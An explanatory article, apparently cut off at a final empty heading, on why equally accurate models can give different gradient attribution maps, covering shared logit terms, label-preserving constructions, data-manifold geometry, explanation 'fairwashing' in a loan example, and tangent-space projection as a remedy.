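# Why equally good models give different gradient explanations

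## What is a gradient attribution map, and when do two models count as equivalent?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a machine-learning model's output. For a given input, such as a photograph or a row in a table of patients, an attribution method gives each feature (each pixel or column) a score meant to express how much it mattered to the output. The full set of scores for one input is an attribution map, also called a saliency map when the input is an image. Gradient methods compute the scores from derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly.

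Retraining a network from different random starting weights usually produces another network of about the same accuracy, which often makes the same predictions. However, its gradient map for the same input can look quite different. If someone treats one of these maps as the reason for a prediction, they are relying on something that depends partly on the random start. How serious this is depends on what "the same predictions" means, because the phrase can refer to several standards, some much stricter than others.

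### From a derivative to a map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to networks that sort photographs into a thousand classes. They began with a linear model, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function (the first-order Taylor expansion) approximates it close to any particular image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel, and together they form a vector called the input gradient. One backward pass computes all of them.

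For example, suppose a model computes the score S = x1² + 3·x2 − x1·x3 from three features. At the input (1, 2, 4), the score is 3. The derivatives with respect to x1, x2 and x3 are 2·x1 − x3, 3 and −x1, which equal −2, 3 and −1 at this input. Raising x1 from 1 to 1.01 should therefore lower the score by about 0.02, and the actual new score is 2.9801.

Turning (−2, 3, −1) into a map requires some choices. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs, which gives (2, 3, 1), and for colour images they kept only the largest of a pixel's three channel values. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found the signs informative for handwritten digits, which are always white. They got clearer maps without signs on ordinary photographs, where a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one can produce opposite signs. Others multiply each derivative by the feature's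 value, which here gives (−2, 6, −4) and makes feature 3 larger in magnitude than feature 1. The map also depends on which output is differentiated. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit, the raw score a classifier gives a class before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. They wanted to concentrate on the class in question, and its probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

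Three well-known methods build on the gradient. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its actual and baseline values. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of the input with random noise added. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer in an image network, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part as a coarse heat map.

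### Two copies of one feature

A linear model with two weights shows the problem. Suppose a data set has two features, x1 and x2, where x2 is an exact copy of x1, and the target also equals x1. A model of the form w1·x1 + w2·x2 then outputs (w1 + w2)·x1 on every row, so it fits the data perfectly whenever its weights sum to 1.

The gradient of such a model is (w1, w2) at every input. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) therefore give three models with zero error and identical outputs on every row, but incompatible maps. The first map attributes the output entirely to feature 1, the second entirely to feature 2, and the third assigns both features large attributions with opposite signs.

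All three models output 3 on the row (3, 3). On the input (3, 2), which cannot occur in this data set, they output 3, 2 and 7. A partial derivative measures the effect of changing one feature while holding the other fixed, but in these data the two features never change separately. The data do determine the effect of raising both copies together, so a one-unit rise in both raises the output by 1 in every perfectly fitting model.

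Each of the three maps is faithful, meaning that it reflects what its own model computes. Problems arise when someone treats a map as a description of the data or of the prediction that all three models share.

### Grades of agreement

"Equally good" and "equivalent" can mean any of the following, from the weakest standard to the strongest.

| What must match | Where | Does this fix the input gradient? |
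|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | On average over the data | No |
| Predicted labels | At each data point | No |
| Probabilities | At each data point | No |
| Probabilities | At every possible input | Yes for the probabilities, no for the logits |
| Logits | At every possible input | Yes |

Equal accuracy is a weak test of equivalence. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs if they make their errors on different inputs. Researchers call such conflicts predictive multiplicity. They are a separate problem from conflicting attribution maps, because we should not expect models that make different predictions to have the same explanation.

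Equal labels remove that objection but constrain the gradient very little, even if the labels match on every possible input. For example, suppose two two-class models answer "yes" whenever their scores are positive, and the scores are x1 and x1·(1 + x2²). The scores always have the same sign, so the models always give the same answer. At the input (1, 1), however, their gradients are (1, 0) and (2, 2), so feature 2 has no effect in the first model but counts as much as feature 1 in the second.

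Most experiments with retrained networks use a standard of equivalence between equal labels and equal probabilities on the data. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained up to 100 networks per data set, varying only the starting weights, and kept those within 5% of the best accuracy. The average distance between the networks' output probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from about 0.002 to 0.03 across the four data sets. They compared two networks' maps only on inputs where both chose the same label. The experiment is a fair test of attribution disagreement (different maps from equivalent models for the same input by the same method), though the outputs are close rather than equal. The duplicated-feature models meet a stricter standard, since their outputs on the data match exactly.

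It matters whether a map is computed from probabilities or logits because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount varies with the input, it changes the logit gradients. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two models can therefore behave identically around an input and have the same probability maps but very different logit maps.

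### Equal in a region, equal in gradient

The derivative of a function f at an input x, with respect to feature i, is the limit of [f(x + h) − f(x)] / h, where h is a step along that feature alone and shrinks towards zero. If another function g equals f throughout some open region around x, however small, then this fraction is the same for both functions once h is small enough, so their gradients at x are equal if they exist. This holds regardless of how many layers each model has or how it was trained. So if two models' gradients for the same kind of output differ at x, their outputs must differ somewhere arbitrarily close to x.

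Two models that agree on an open region, where there is room to move in every direction from each point, have the same gradients there. Agreeing at infinitely many separate points does not guarantee this. The functions f(x) and f(x) + sin(πx) agree at every whole number, but their slopes differ by about 3.14 at each one. Nearly equal outputs don't guarantee it either. Adding 0.01·sin(10,000x) to a function never changes its value by more than 0.01, but it can change the slope by 100. In the duplicated-feature example, the models agree along the line x1 = x2, but a line in a plane is not an open region, so their gradients can differ.

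Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, even if the networks work differently inside. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give identical attributions for any two such networks. Gradients satisfy the axiom because the chain rule guarantees that working backwards through the intermediate layers gives the same derivative as differentiating the output directly. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation violate it because they pass finite differences back through the layers instead of derivatives, and finite differences do not obey the chain rule in general.

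The axiom covers only models that compute the same function, so it does not guarantee that equally good models get equal maps. Sundararajan and colleagues had in mind a network with more parameters than it needs, where training might stop at either of two parameter settings that compute the same function. Two training runs on real data normally end at different functions that agree closely on the data. The models (1, 0) and (5, −4) are also different functions, so the axiom does not require their maps to match. The axiom applies to whichever output the method explains, so a method that differentiates logits is guaranteed to give equal maps only for networks with equal logits.

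### From Breiman to the "multiplicity problem"

Statisticians knew well before saliency maps that different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses tell different stories of the same incident. In linear regression, for example, one can choose five variables from 30 candidates in about 140,000 ways, and many of the resulting equations will generally fit within 1% of the best. Breiman wrote out three such equations. Only one variable, x8, appears in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in another. The coefficients of a linear model are its gradient, so these equations already gave conflicting gradient maps. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, each time from new random weights,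 and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, notes that he quoted a 1989 warning by the statisticians McCullagh and Nelder that data often point almost equally to several models.

Later work formalized the effect as a set of models that can sometimes be computed. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as every model f in a chosen class with training loss(f) ≤ loss(best) + θ, where "best" is the best-fitting model in the class and θ is a tolerance the analyst picks. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) had measured the tolerance from a reference model fixed in advance, such as a decision rule already in use at a hospital. It used the set to report a range for each variable's importance across all the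 good models.

For the duplicated feature, the squared-error loss of the model (w1, w2) is (w1 + w2 − 1)² times the average of x1², so the Rashomon set at zero tolerance is the line w1 + w2 = 1. A positive tolerance widens the line into an infinitely long strip, which still contains models such as (1000, −999). Rudin reports that programs can now list every member of the Rashomon set for sparse decision trees. For neural networks, experimenters commonly sample the set by retraining.

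Membership in a Rashomon set requires only similar loss, so it doesn't directly constrain predicted labels or explanations. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish three things: how many near-optimal models there are, how often their predictions conflict, and how much models that predict the same class for an input differ in the features they associate with that prediction. They call the third decision-basis multiplicity, which is much the same as what Müller and colleagues call solution diversity.

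Suraj Srinivas's *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* states the case against gradient maps in its most general form. He argues that training minimises a loss on a model's outputs, while interpreters look at gradients and internal features, which the loss does not determine. Two models can agree on infinitely many individual predictions and still have significantly different gradients. (Breiman had also used the term "multiplicity problem", for variable selection.) A reader replied that it would be better to consider models which "agree nearly everywhere of interest", because gradients partly measure behaviour in regions that no realistic input reaches. This framing is closer to what happens in practice. Infinitely many points of agreement can still be isolated from one another, like the whole numbers in the sine example, whereas the duplicated-feature models agree on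 every input that can occur and differ only on inputs that cannot.

### Two problems that look similar

Most explanation techniques operate on a single, fixed model, as Brunet, Anderson and Zemel observe in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*. The better-known complaints about attribution also concern one model at a time. One complaint is that different methods give different answers for the same model and input. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered this in their daily work. Another is that attribution maps are fragile. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows that a slight change to an input can transform a network's map without changing the predicted label.

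Sensitivity to input perturbations and noisy gradients can both occur alongside attribution disagreement, but neither is necessary for it. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so perturbing the input can't change its map, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, returns the same scores. The linear models with weights (1, 0) and (5, −4) have neither problem, but their maps still conflict.

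## Can two models give the same outputs on every input and still have different gradients?

Two models whose logits match on every input also have matching logit gradients. However, people who use a classifier usually see only its probabilities or its chosen label, and many different sets of logits can produce the same probabilities or label. Each construction below starts with a working model and builds a second one with a very different gradient. The two models have the same probabilities on every input in the first construction, only the same labels in the second, and nearly equal outputs everywhere in the third.

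### Adding the same function to every logit

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that it also leaves the loss unchanged and adds the gradient of g to every logit's gradient.

For example, suppose a two-class model has the logits (2x1, 0). Adding g = 5x2 to both gives (2x1 + 5x2, 5x2). Their difference is still 2x1, so the probabilities are the same on every input. But the first logit's gradient changes from (2, 0) to (2, 5), so feature 2 now has the largest score in the map even though it has no effect on the probabilities. With g = −2x1, the logits become (0, −2x1), and the map for class 1 is blank. The right choice of g can turn any one logit into any function.

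Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a standard image network. They summed the activations in the top left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The probabilities stayed the same, but Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from logits moved to the upper left corner of the image. These heatmaps highlighted the same corner for both "soccer ball" and "maze" in the same photograph. Heatmaps computed from probabilities did not change. The demonstration covers only a few images, but the algebra is general. Anyone could upload such a model to a public repository, and tests of its output probabilities would not reveal the change.

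Other heatmap methods have the same weakness. In the original class activation map, each class has one weight per channel of the last convolutional layer, and the map is the weighted sum of the channels. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows that adding δ to every class's weight for one channel adds δ times that channel to every map without changing the probabilities. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) proves a broader result for HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM whose map values sum to the logit. Adding any single matrix to every class's map gives new maps that correspond to the same probabilities.

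Training on the loss alone can't remove a shared term, because the loss doesn't depend on it, but plain gradient descent doesn't build one up in the last layer either. The derivative of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so the updates to the classes' last-layer weights also sum to zero, and the average weight vector stays at its random starting value. With a thousand classes, that average is usually close to zero.

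Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each weight's update separately, so the updates no longer cancel. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) links a shared drift of this kind to a known instability in language model training, in which the logits grow very large. Its fix subtracts the average last-layer vector from every token's vector, which sets the mean logit to zero and leaves the probabilities and loss unchanged. The amount subtracted from the logits varies with the input, so the fix also changes the logit gradients. The paper studies training stability and does not examine attribution.

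In ordinary image classifiers the shared term seems to be small. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) computed Grad-CAM maps for 5,000 images on four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They used first the target logit, then the target logit minus the average of the other classes' logits. The mean squared difference between the two sets of maps, scaled from 0 to 1, was below 0.001. So arbitrary shared terms probably contribute little to the logit maps of normally trained networks, even though the probabilities don't rule them out.

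### Should a map explain the logit or the probability?

The best reply to the first construction is to differentiate something that the shared term cannot affect. The probability is one such output. For a target class t with logit z_t and probability p_t, the gradient is

∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t) · [∇z_t − Σ α_s ∇z_s]

where the sum runs over the other classes s, and α_s is class s's share of their combined probability. These shares add up to 1, so a term added to every logit appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. In the two-class example, the bracket is (2, 5) − (0, 5) = (2, 0), as it was before the change. The gradients of the loss and of the difference between two logits are safe for the same reason.

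*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang) derives this weighted contrast and shows that a probability map describes what favours one class over the others, whereas a logit map can highlight features that raise the logits of all the classes together. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the counterpart for Grad-CAM, that the probability map is a weighted sum of the differences between the target class's logit map and those of the other classes.

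Logit and probability gradients lead to measurably different results. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs very slightly in the direction of each gradient. Following the logit gradient mainly raised the logit, while following the probability gradient raised the probability and the accuracy. They also tested Grad-CAM on bird photographs where the network gave substantial probability to two species. They blurred everything except the regions that the map marked as positive for the second-ranked species. That species' probability relative to the top species rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with logit maps and to 0.76 with probability maps.

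Logit gradients are still the more common choice in the explanation literature, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026). Sometimes this choice is unintentional. Wang and Wang note that classifiers built in PyTorch, a popular programming library, usually leave out the softmax step, so a tool applied to them explains the logit even if its method was designed for probabilities. The choice can also affect the quality of the explanation. When *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) switched its method from probabilities to logits, the faithfulness score fell in all nine settings tested, by 0.13 on average.

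Oh and Noh avoid the shared term in another way, by training a second output branch that scores each class separately with a sigmoid function. A class's sigmoid output depends only on its own logit, so a shared term can't cancel out. But the map describes this new branch, even though the prediction still comes from the original one.

Probabilities also have a drawback, because the factor p_t(1 − p_t) is close to zero when the model is very confident. The gradient of the loss shrinks in the same way. In the example, at x1 = 5 the probability of class 1 is 0.99995 and the loss gradient is only about 0.00009 in size. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise, for instance from random variation in training, can easily overwhelm such a small signal. A disturbance of the loss with a slope of 0.001 would be about eleven times as large as this gradient. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution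 Methods, What is Best?* favours probabilities in general but suggests logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM.

How much this objection matters depends on where the noise enters. Random variation in the weights disturbs the logits, and softmax then shrinks the disturbance by the same factor as the signal, so their ratio stays the same. One can also remove the factor by differentiating the log-odds, log(p_t / (1 − p_t)), whose gradient is the bracket in the formula above. At x1 = 5, this gradient is still (2, 0). *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses log-odds for a similar reason when tracing a language model's outputs back to its training data.

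Two models with nearly equal probabilities can still have very different log-odds gradients. Suppose one model has log-odds of 2x1 and another has 2x1 + x2. Wherever x1 is at least 5 and x2 lies between −1 and 1, both probabilities are so close to 1 that they differ by less than 0.0001. Yet the log-odds gradients are (2, 0) and (2, 1), so feature 2 has half as much weight as feature 1 in the second model and none in the first.

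Contrasting the classes also gives only partial protection against someone who retrains a model to make its explanations misleading. Piland and colleagues fine-tuned their four networks to push the Grad-CAM maps towards the edges of the image. Subtracting the average rival logit cut the resulting change in the maps by more than half on three of the networks, but made no real difference on the fourth.

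### Fitting an unrelated function to the labels

Choosing a better output no longer helps if two models need only agree on labels. Take a classifier that answers "yes" where its score h(x) is positive and "no" where it is negative. Let g be any unrelated bounded, continuous, piecewise differentiable function. Black, Leino and Fredrikson prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) that for any ε > 0, there is another score that gives the same label as h on every input and has the same gradient as g at every input more than ε/2 from the decision boundary.

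The proof is easy to follow with a single feature. Let h(x) = x, so the label is "yes" when x is positive and "no" when x is negative, and let g(x) = sin(3x), which stays between −1 and 1.

1. To the right of zero, add 1.1 to g. The new score lies between 0.1 and 2.1, so the label is always "yes".
2. To the left of zero, subtract 1.1. The new score lies between −2.1 and −0.1, so the label is always "no".
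3. Within ε/2 of zero, multiply the new score by the distance to zero divided by ε/2. Both sides then shrink to zero at the boundary and meet without a jump.

Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a slope, so outside the narrow strip the new score has the same slope as g. At x = 1, both models output "yes", but the slope is 1 in the original and about −2.97 in the new model. The feature therefore appears to raise the score in the original model's map and lower it in the new model's.

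With more features, the map can highlight the wrong feature. If h = x1 and g = sin(x2), the label depends only on feature 1, but outside the strip the new model's gradient is (0, cos x2), so the map gives feature 1 a value of zero. The map correctly describes how the model's score responds to tiny changes, but it doesn't show what would change the label.

The two models make the same predictions with different confidence, so one could object that they don't behave alike. If we convert the scores in the one-feature example to probabilities with a sigmoid, then at x = 10 the original model is 99.995% sure of "yes" and the new one is only 53% sure. Black and colleagues suggest that models with identical predictions are likely to have similar loss. That is true if the loss counts errors, but the cross-entropy loss at x = 10 is about 0.00005 for the original model and 0.64 for the new one.

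This objection is weaker for a classifier that is nearly certain about almost everything. We can shift g by 11 instead of 1.1, which puts the new score between 10 and 12 on the "yes" side and between −12 and −10 on the "no" side. The new model is then more than 99.99% sure of its answer everywhere outside the strip. If the original is equally sure on all the data, and no data lie in the strip, the two models' probabilities on the data agree to within 0.0001, even though their gradients are unrelated.

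### Adding a small, fast ripple

The third construction is the fast sine wave described earlier. Srinivas and Fleuret add ε·sin(mx) to a model's loss, but it works for any other output too, including log-odds and probabilities. Adding it can change the slope by up to ε·m, which is 10 when ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000.

Suppose a two-class model has log-odds of 2x, so its slope is 2 everywhere. Adding this ripple makes the slope swing between −8 and 12, and x has to move only about 0.0003 to go from one extreme to the other. The slopes of the probabilities differ too. At x = 0, where both models give a probability of 0.5, the probability's slope is 0.5 in the original model and 3 in the rippled one. The two models predict different labels only for inputs within 0.0005 of the decision boundary. In a model with many features, a ripple in their sum, ε·sin(m(x1 + x2 + …)), can change every feature's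 derivative by up to 10 at once while changing the output by at most 0.001.

The best reply is that such a ripple is too fine to matter for any change someone could make to an input. Ordinary digital images store brightness in 256 levels, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and about six full waves of the ripple fit between two neighbouring levels. If the two models' outputs never differ by more than ε, their average slopes over a step of length h differ by at most 2ε/h, which is 0.02 for a step of 0.1. Models with nearly equal outputs therefore respond in nearly the same way to a reasonably large change, even though their gradients at a single point can differ by almost any amount.

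The ripple shows what is possible, but it is not evidence that trained networks contain waves this fine. Limiting how quickly a model's slope can change would rule out such waves, so several proposed remedies make networks smoother.

When the explained output is a probability, a difference of logits or the log-odds, a term shared by all the logits can no longer change the map. The other two sources of difference remain whichever output one picks, because models that share only their labels, or whose outputs are only nearly equal, are different functions and can have different gradients.

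## What does agreement on the data leave undetermined?

People usually check that two models agree by comparing their outputs on realistic inputs, such as photographs or actual loan applications. These inputs fill very little of the space of possible inputs. For example, setting every pixel of an image at random almost always gives static. Many researchers therefore assume that real data lie on or near a data manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Its dimension, d, is the number of independent ways a real input can change slightly and stay realistic. A handwritten digit, for instance, can become thicker or more slanted. The full space has D dimensions, one per input feature.

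### The tangent part and the normal part

At any point on the manifold, d directions run along it (the tangent directions) and D − d directions are perpendicular to it (the normal directions). Every gradient is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part. In the duplicated-feature example, the data lie on the line x1 = x2, so the tangent direction is (1, 1) and the normal direction is (1, −1). The gradients of the three perfectly fitting models split like this:

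| Gradient | Tangent part | Normal part |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (5, −4) | (0.5, 0.5) | (4.5, −4.5) |

If two differentiable models give the same output everywhere on the manifold, the tangent parts of their gradients must match. Moving an input along a curve within the manifold changes both outputs at the same rate, and that rate depends only on the tangent part of each gradient. The normal parts can differ because they describe how the outputs change as the input leaves the manifold, where the models can behave differently.

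The same holds for curved manifolds, except that the tangent directions change from point to point. Suppose the data lie on the circle x1² + x2² = 1 and a model outputs x2. Adding 5·(x1² + x2² − 1) to the model does not change its output on the circle, because the bracket is zero there. But at (1, 0), where the tangent is vertical, the gradient changes from (0, 1) to (10, 1), while its tangent part stays (0, 1).

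### The extension theorem

In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved that a function's values on a manifold do not constrain the normal part of its gradient. For any smooth function on the manifold and any smoothly varying choice of normal vectors, there is a smooth function on the whole input space that has the same values on the manifold and the chosen vectors as the normal part of its gradient there.

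1. Near any point on the manifold, bend the coordinates so that the first d run along the manifold and the other D − d are all zero on it.
2. Start with the original function of the first d coordinates. For each of the others, add the coordinate multiplied by the slope we want in that direction. These terms are zero on the manifold, so they change the slopes there but not the values.
3. One set of bent coordinates rarely covers the whole manifold, so blend the local functions using smooth weights that add up to 1 everywhere. All the local functions have the same value at a point on the manifold, so blending doesn't change it. The slopes of the weights add up to zero, so they don't disturb the gradient either.

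So for any classifier with bounded derivatives and any target map, there is another classifier with identical outputs on the manifold whose gradient map is close to the target. If both maps are scaled so that every entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5, two entries can differ by at most 1. The D − d normal entries match the target exactly. The d tangent entries cannot change, and each adds at most 1 to the total squared error. The mean squared error over all D entries is therefore at most d/D, which is 0.01 if d is 10 and D is 1,000.

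Anders and colleagues also tested the theorem by building image classifiers whose explanation maps matched a chosen target with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Accuracy typically changed by about 0.2%, though it fell by up to 0.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The theorem requires the data to lie exactly on a manifold, which *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) calls an idealisation even for images. Noise spreads real data into a thin layer around the manifold. Two models that agree exactly throughout this layer have the same gradients inside it, because the layer is an open region. However, approximate agreement over a thin layer constrains the gradients only weakly. If the models' outputs differ by at most 0.01 within a layer that extends 0.001 to either side of the manifold, their average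 slopes across the layer can differ by 10.

The theorem is also useful only if d is much smaller than D, and estimates of d vary widely. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) collects published estimates for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Older estimates infer d from the distances between neighbouring images, while newer ones use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The table compares these estimates with the usual input sizes.

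| Data set | Method | Estimated d | D | d/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Neighbour distances | 7–13 | 784 | 0.009–0.017 |
| MNIST, single digits | Diffusion model | 66–152 | 784 | 0.08–0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neighbour distances | 13–26 | 3,072 | 0.004–0.008 |
| ImageNet | Neighbour distances | 26–43 | 150,528 | 0.0002–0.0003 |

Estimates of the intrinsic dimension d can be far off even when the answer is known. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) tests eight estimators on photographs of a sculpted face that vary in only three ways, two for the camera position and one for the lighting. The estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. For images of the digit 1, the same estimators gave dimensions from about 8 to 85. A single d may not exist, since *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports estimates ranging from 66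 for the digit 1 to 120 for the digit 2.

Still, all of these estimates are well below the number of pixels, and *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) reached the same conclusion for seven image data sets. The bound is very tight for ImageNet but may be almost uninformative for MNIST, because two maps with random entries between −0.5 and 0.5 have an average mean squared error of about 0.17, which is below the highest value in the table.

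The rescaling makes the bound weaker than it looks, because many attribution maps are close to zero at most pixels. Suppose a target map for MNIST gives 40 of the 784 pixels a score of 0.5 and the rest zero. A map of all zeros has an error of 0.013, which satisfies the bound of 0.017 for d = 13 even though the map highlights none of those 40 pixels.

Another problem is that the proof counts entries in the bent coordinates, but a real map has one entry per pixel or column. The bound can fail in the original features. With the duplicated feature, d/D is 1/2. Suppose a model's gradient is (−0.5, −0.5) and the target map is (0.5, 0.5). Any model that agrees with this one on the data has derivatives that sum to −1, so the closest possible map is (−0.5, −0.5), with an error of 1.

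We can avoid both problems by measuring how much of the target another model can reproduce. The other model can match the target's whole normal part but not its tangent part. Scaling up the normal part makes the original tangent part negligible in comparison. If the target is unrelated to the manifold, its tangent part makes up d/D of the map's squared length on average. That is less than a thousandth for ImageNet and about a fifth for MNIST at the highest estimate. Another model can therefore reproduce most of a typical map, even under the assumptions least favourable to the theorem.

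### Income and tax

Anders and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a bank that uses logistic regression to approve loans. The model's features are gender (1 for men and −1 for women), income and tax, and tax is always 0.4 times income. The weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) discriminate heavily against women. But 0.4·income − tax is zero for every real applicant, so the bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing any decision. Adding 1,000 times this amount gives the weights (0.9, 400.1, −1000).

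For a man with an income of 0.5, on a scale where the highest income is 1, and tax of 0.2, the first model's score is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. The second model's score is 0.9 + 200.05 − 200, which is also 0.95, so both give him a 72% chance of approval. Gender accounts for 90% of the total size of the first gradient map but 0.06% of the second. Someone who saw only the second map would probably conclude that the bank based its decisions on income and tax.

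Gender's score is 0.9 in both maps and only looks small in the second by comparison with the other scores. A nonlinear model can reduce it to zero. Gender takes only two values in these data, so the applicants lie on two separate lines with nobody in between. Suppose we replace 0.9·gender with 1.35·gender − 0.45·gender³. The new expression still equals 0.9 for men and −0.9 for women, but its slope, 1.35 − 1.35·gender², is zero for both. The new model therefore makes the same decision about every applicant as the first, but its gradient map gives gender a score of zero.

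### Keeping only the tangent part

Anders and colleagues propose projecting each gradient onto the tangent directions, which removes the normal part. In the loan example, they treat gender as continuous, so the tangent directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0.4).

Projecting onto the first direction keeps the gender score of 0.9. For the second direction, we multiply each model's weights by the matching entries of (0, 1, 0.4) and add the results. This gives 0.1 for the first model and 400.1 − 400 = 0.1 for the second. Dividing by the direction's squared length, 1.16, gives about 0.086, and multiplying the direction by this number gives (0, 0.086, 0.034). Both models therefore have the projected map (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), which shows the discrimination clearly.

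However, the result depends on treating gender as continuous. Strictly speaking, only income and tax change along each of the two lines, so gender is a normal direction. Projection then gives the map (0, 0.086, 0.034), which removes the evidence of discrimination. For a feature like this, it is safer to compare the model's scores at the two values directly. Changing gender from −1 to 1 while holding income and tax fixed raises the score by 1.8 in both linear models and the nonlinear one.

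For images, one has to estimate the tangent directions. Anders and colleagues used two methods:

- For MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), they found each image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat 30-dimensional plane to them.
- For CIFAR-10, the nearest neighbours were not slightly altered versions of the image, so a plane through them would have been meaningless. Instead, they trained an autoencoder for each class. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. The derivatives of the rebuilt image with respect to the code show how the image can change, and the strongest of these directions served as the tangent directions.

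The second method took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and Anders and colleagues describe ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging. After projection, the maps of the original and altered networks looked similar and were less noisy than before. Projected maps also changed considerably less when the team altered networks specifically to manipulate them.

Both methods require choosing how many directions to keep. Anders and colleagues chose 30 by checking how well the plane reproduced the images, but estimates for MNIST range from 7 to 152. Keeping too few directions discards information that the data determine, while keeping too many retains some of the arbitrary part.

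Image generators may make it possible to find the directions with less computation. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) shows that a diffusion model's output at very low noise approximates the normal directions. It uses this to estimate d. *How to Guide Your Flow* proves a related result for flow models, another type of generator. If the data lie exactly on a manifold, multiplying a gradient by the transpose of the model's derivative matrix removes the normal part. The paper uses this to steer image generation.

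### What projection gives up

A projected map does not show how a model responds to unrealistic inputs, and some of those inputs may become realistic later. Suppose the tax rate rises from 40% to 41%. The man with an income of 0.5 now pays 0.205 in tax. The first model still gives him a 72% chance of approval, but the second model's score falls to −4.05, which is a chance of under 2%. This difference is visible only in the raw gradient, where the second model has a weight of −1,000 on tax, because the two projected maps are identical. Projection is therefore useful for describing what a model does with the current data, but can mislead about what it will do when the data change.

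The projected map is also no longer faithful feature by feature, since it gives tax a value of 0.034 even though the first model ignores tax. How it splits the credit between income and tax depends on the units. If the bank recorded tax in units that made it numerically equal to income, both features would get 0.05. The data determine only their joint effect, a rise of 0.1 in the score when income rises by 1 and tax rises by 0.4.

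*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) formally requires that any two models that agree on the data receive identical attributions. This is much stricter than implementation invariance, which covers only models that agree on all inputs. The paper tests the gradient method against this requirement on series where the second value is always a fixed multiple of the first. One model uses only the second value, and the other adds a term that is zero on all such series. The gradient method failed because it gave the first value a score of 0 in one model and 0.25 in the other.

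The paper treats zero as the correct score in both cases, but requiring equal maps does not determine which map the models should all have. A third model could use only the first value and still agree with the other two on the data.

### Is the normal part just noise?

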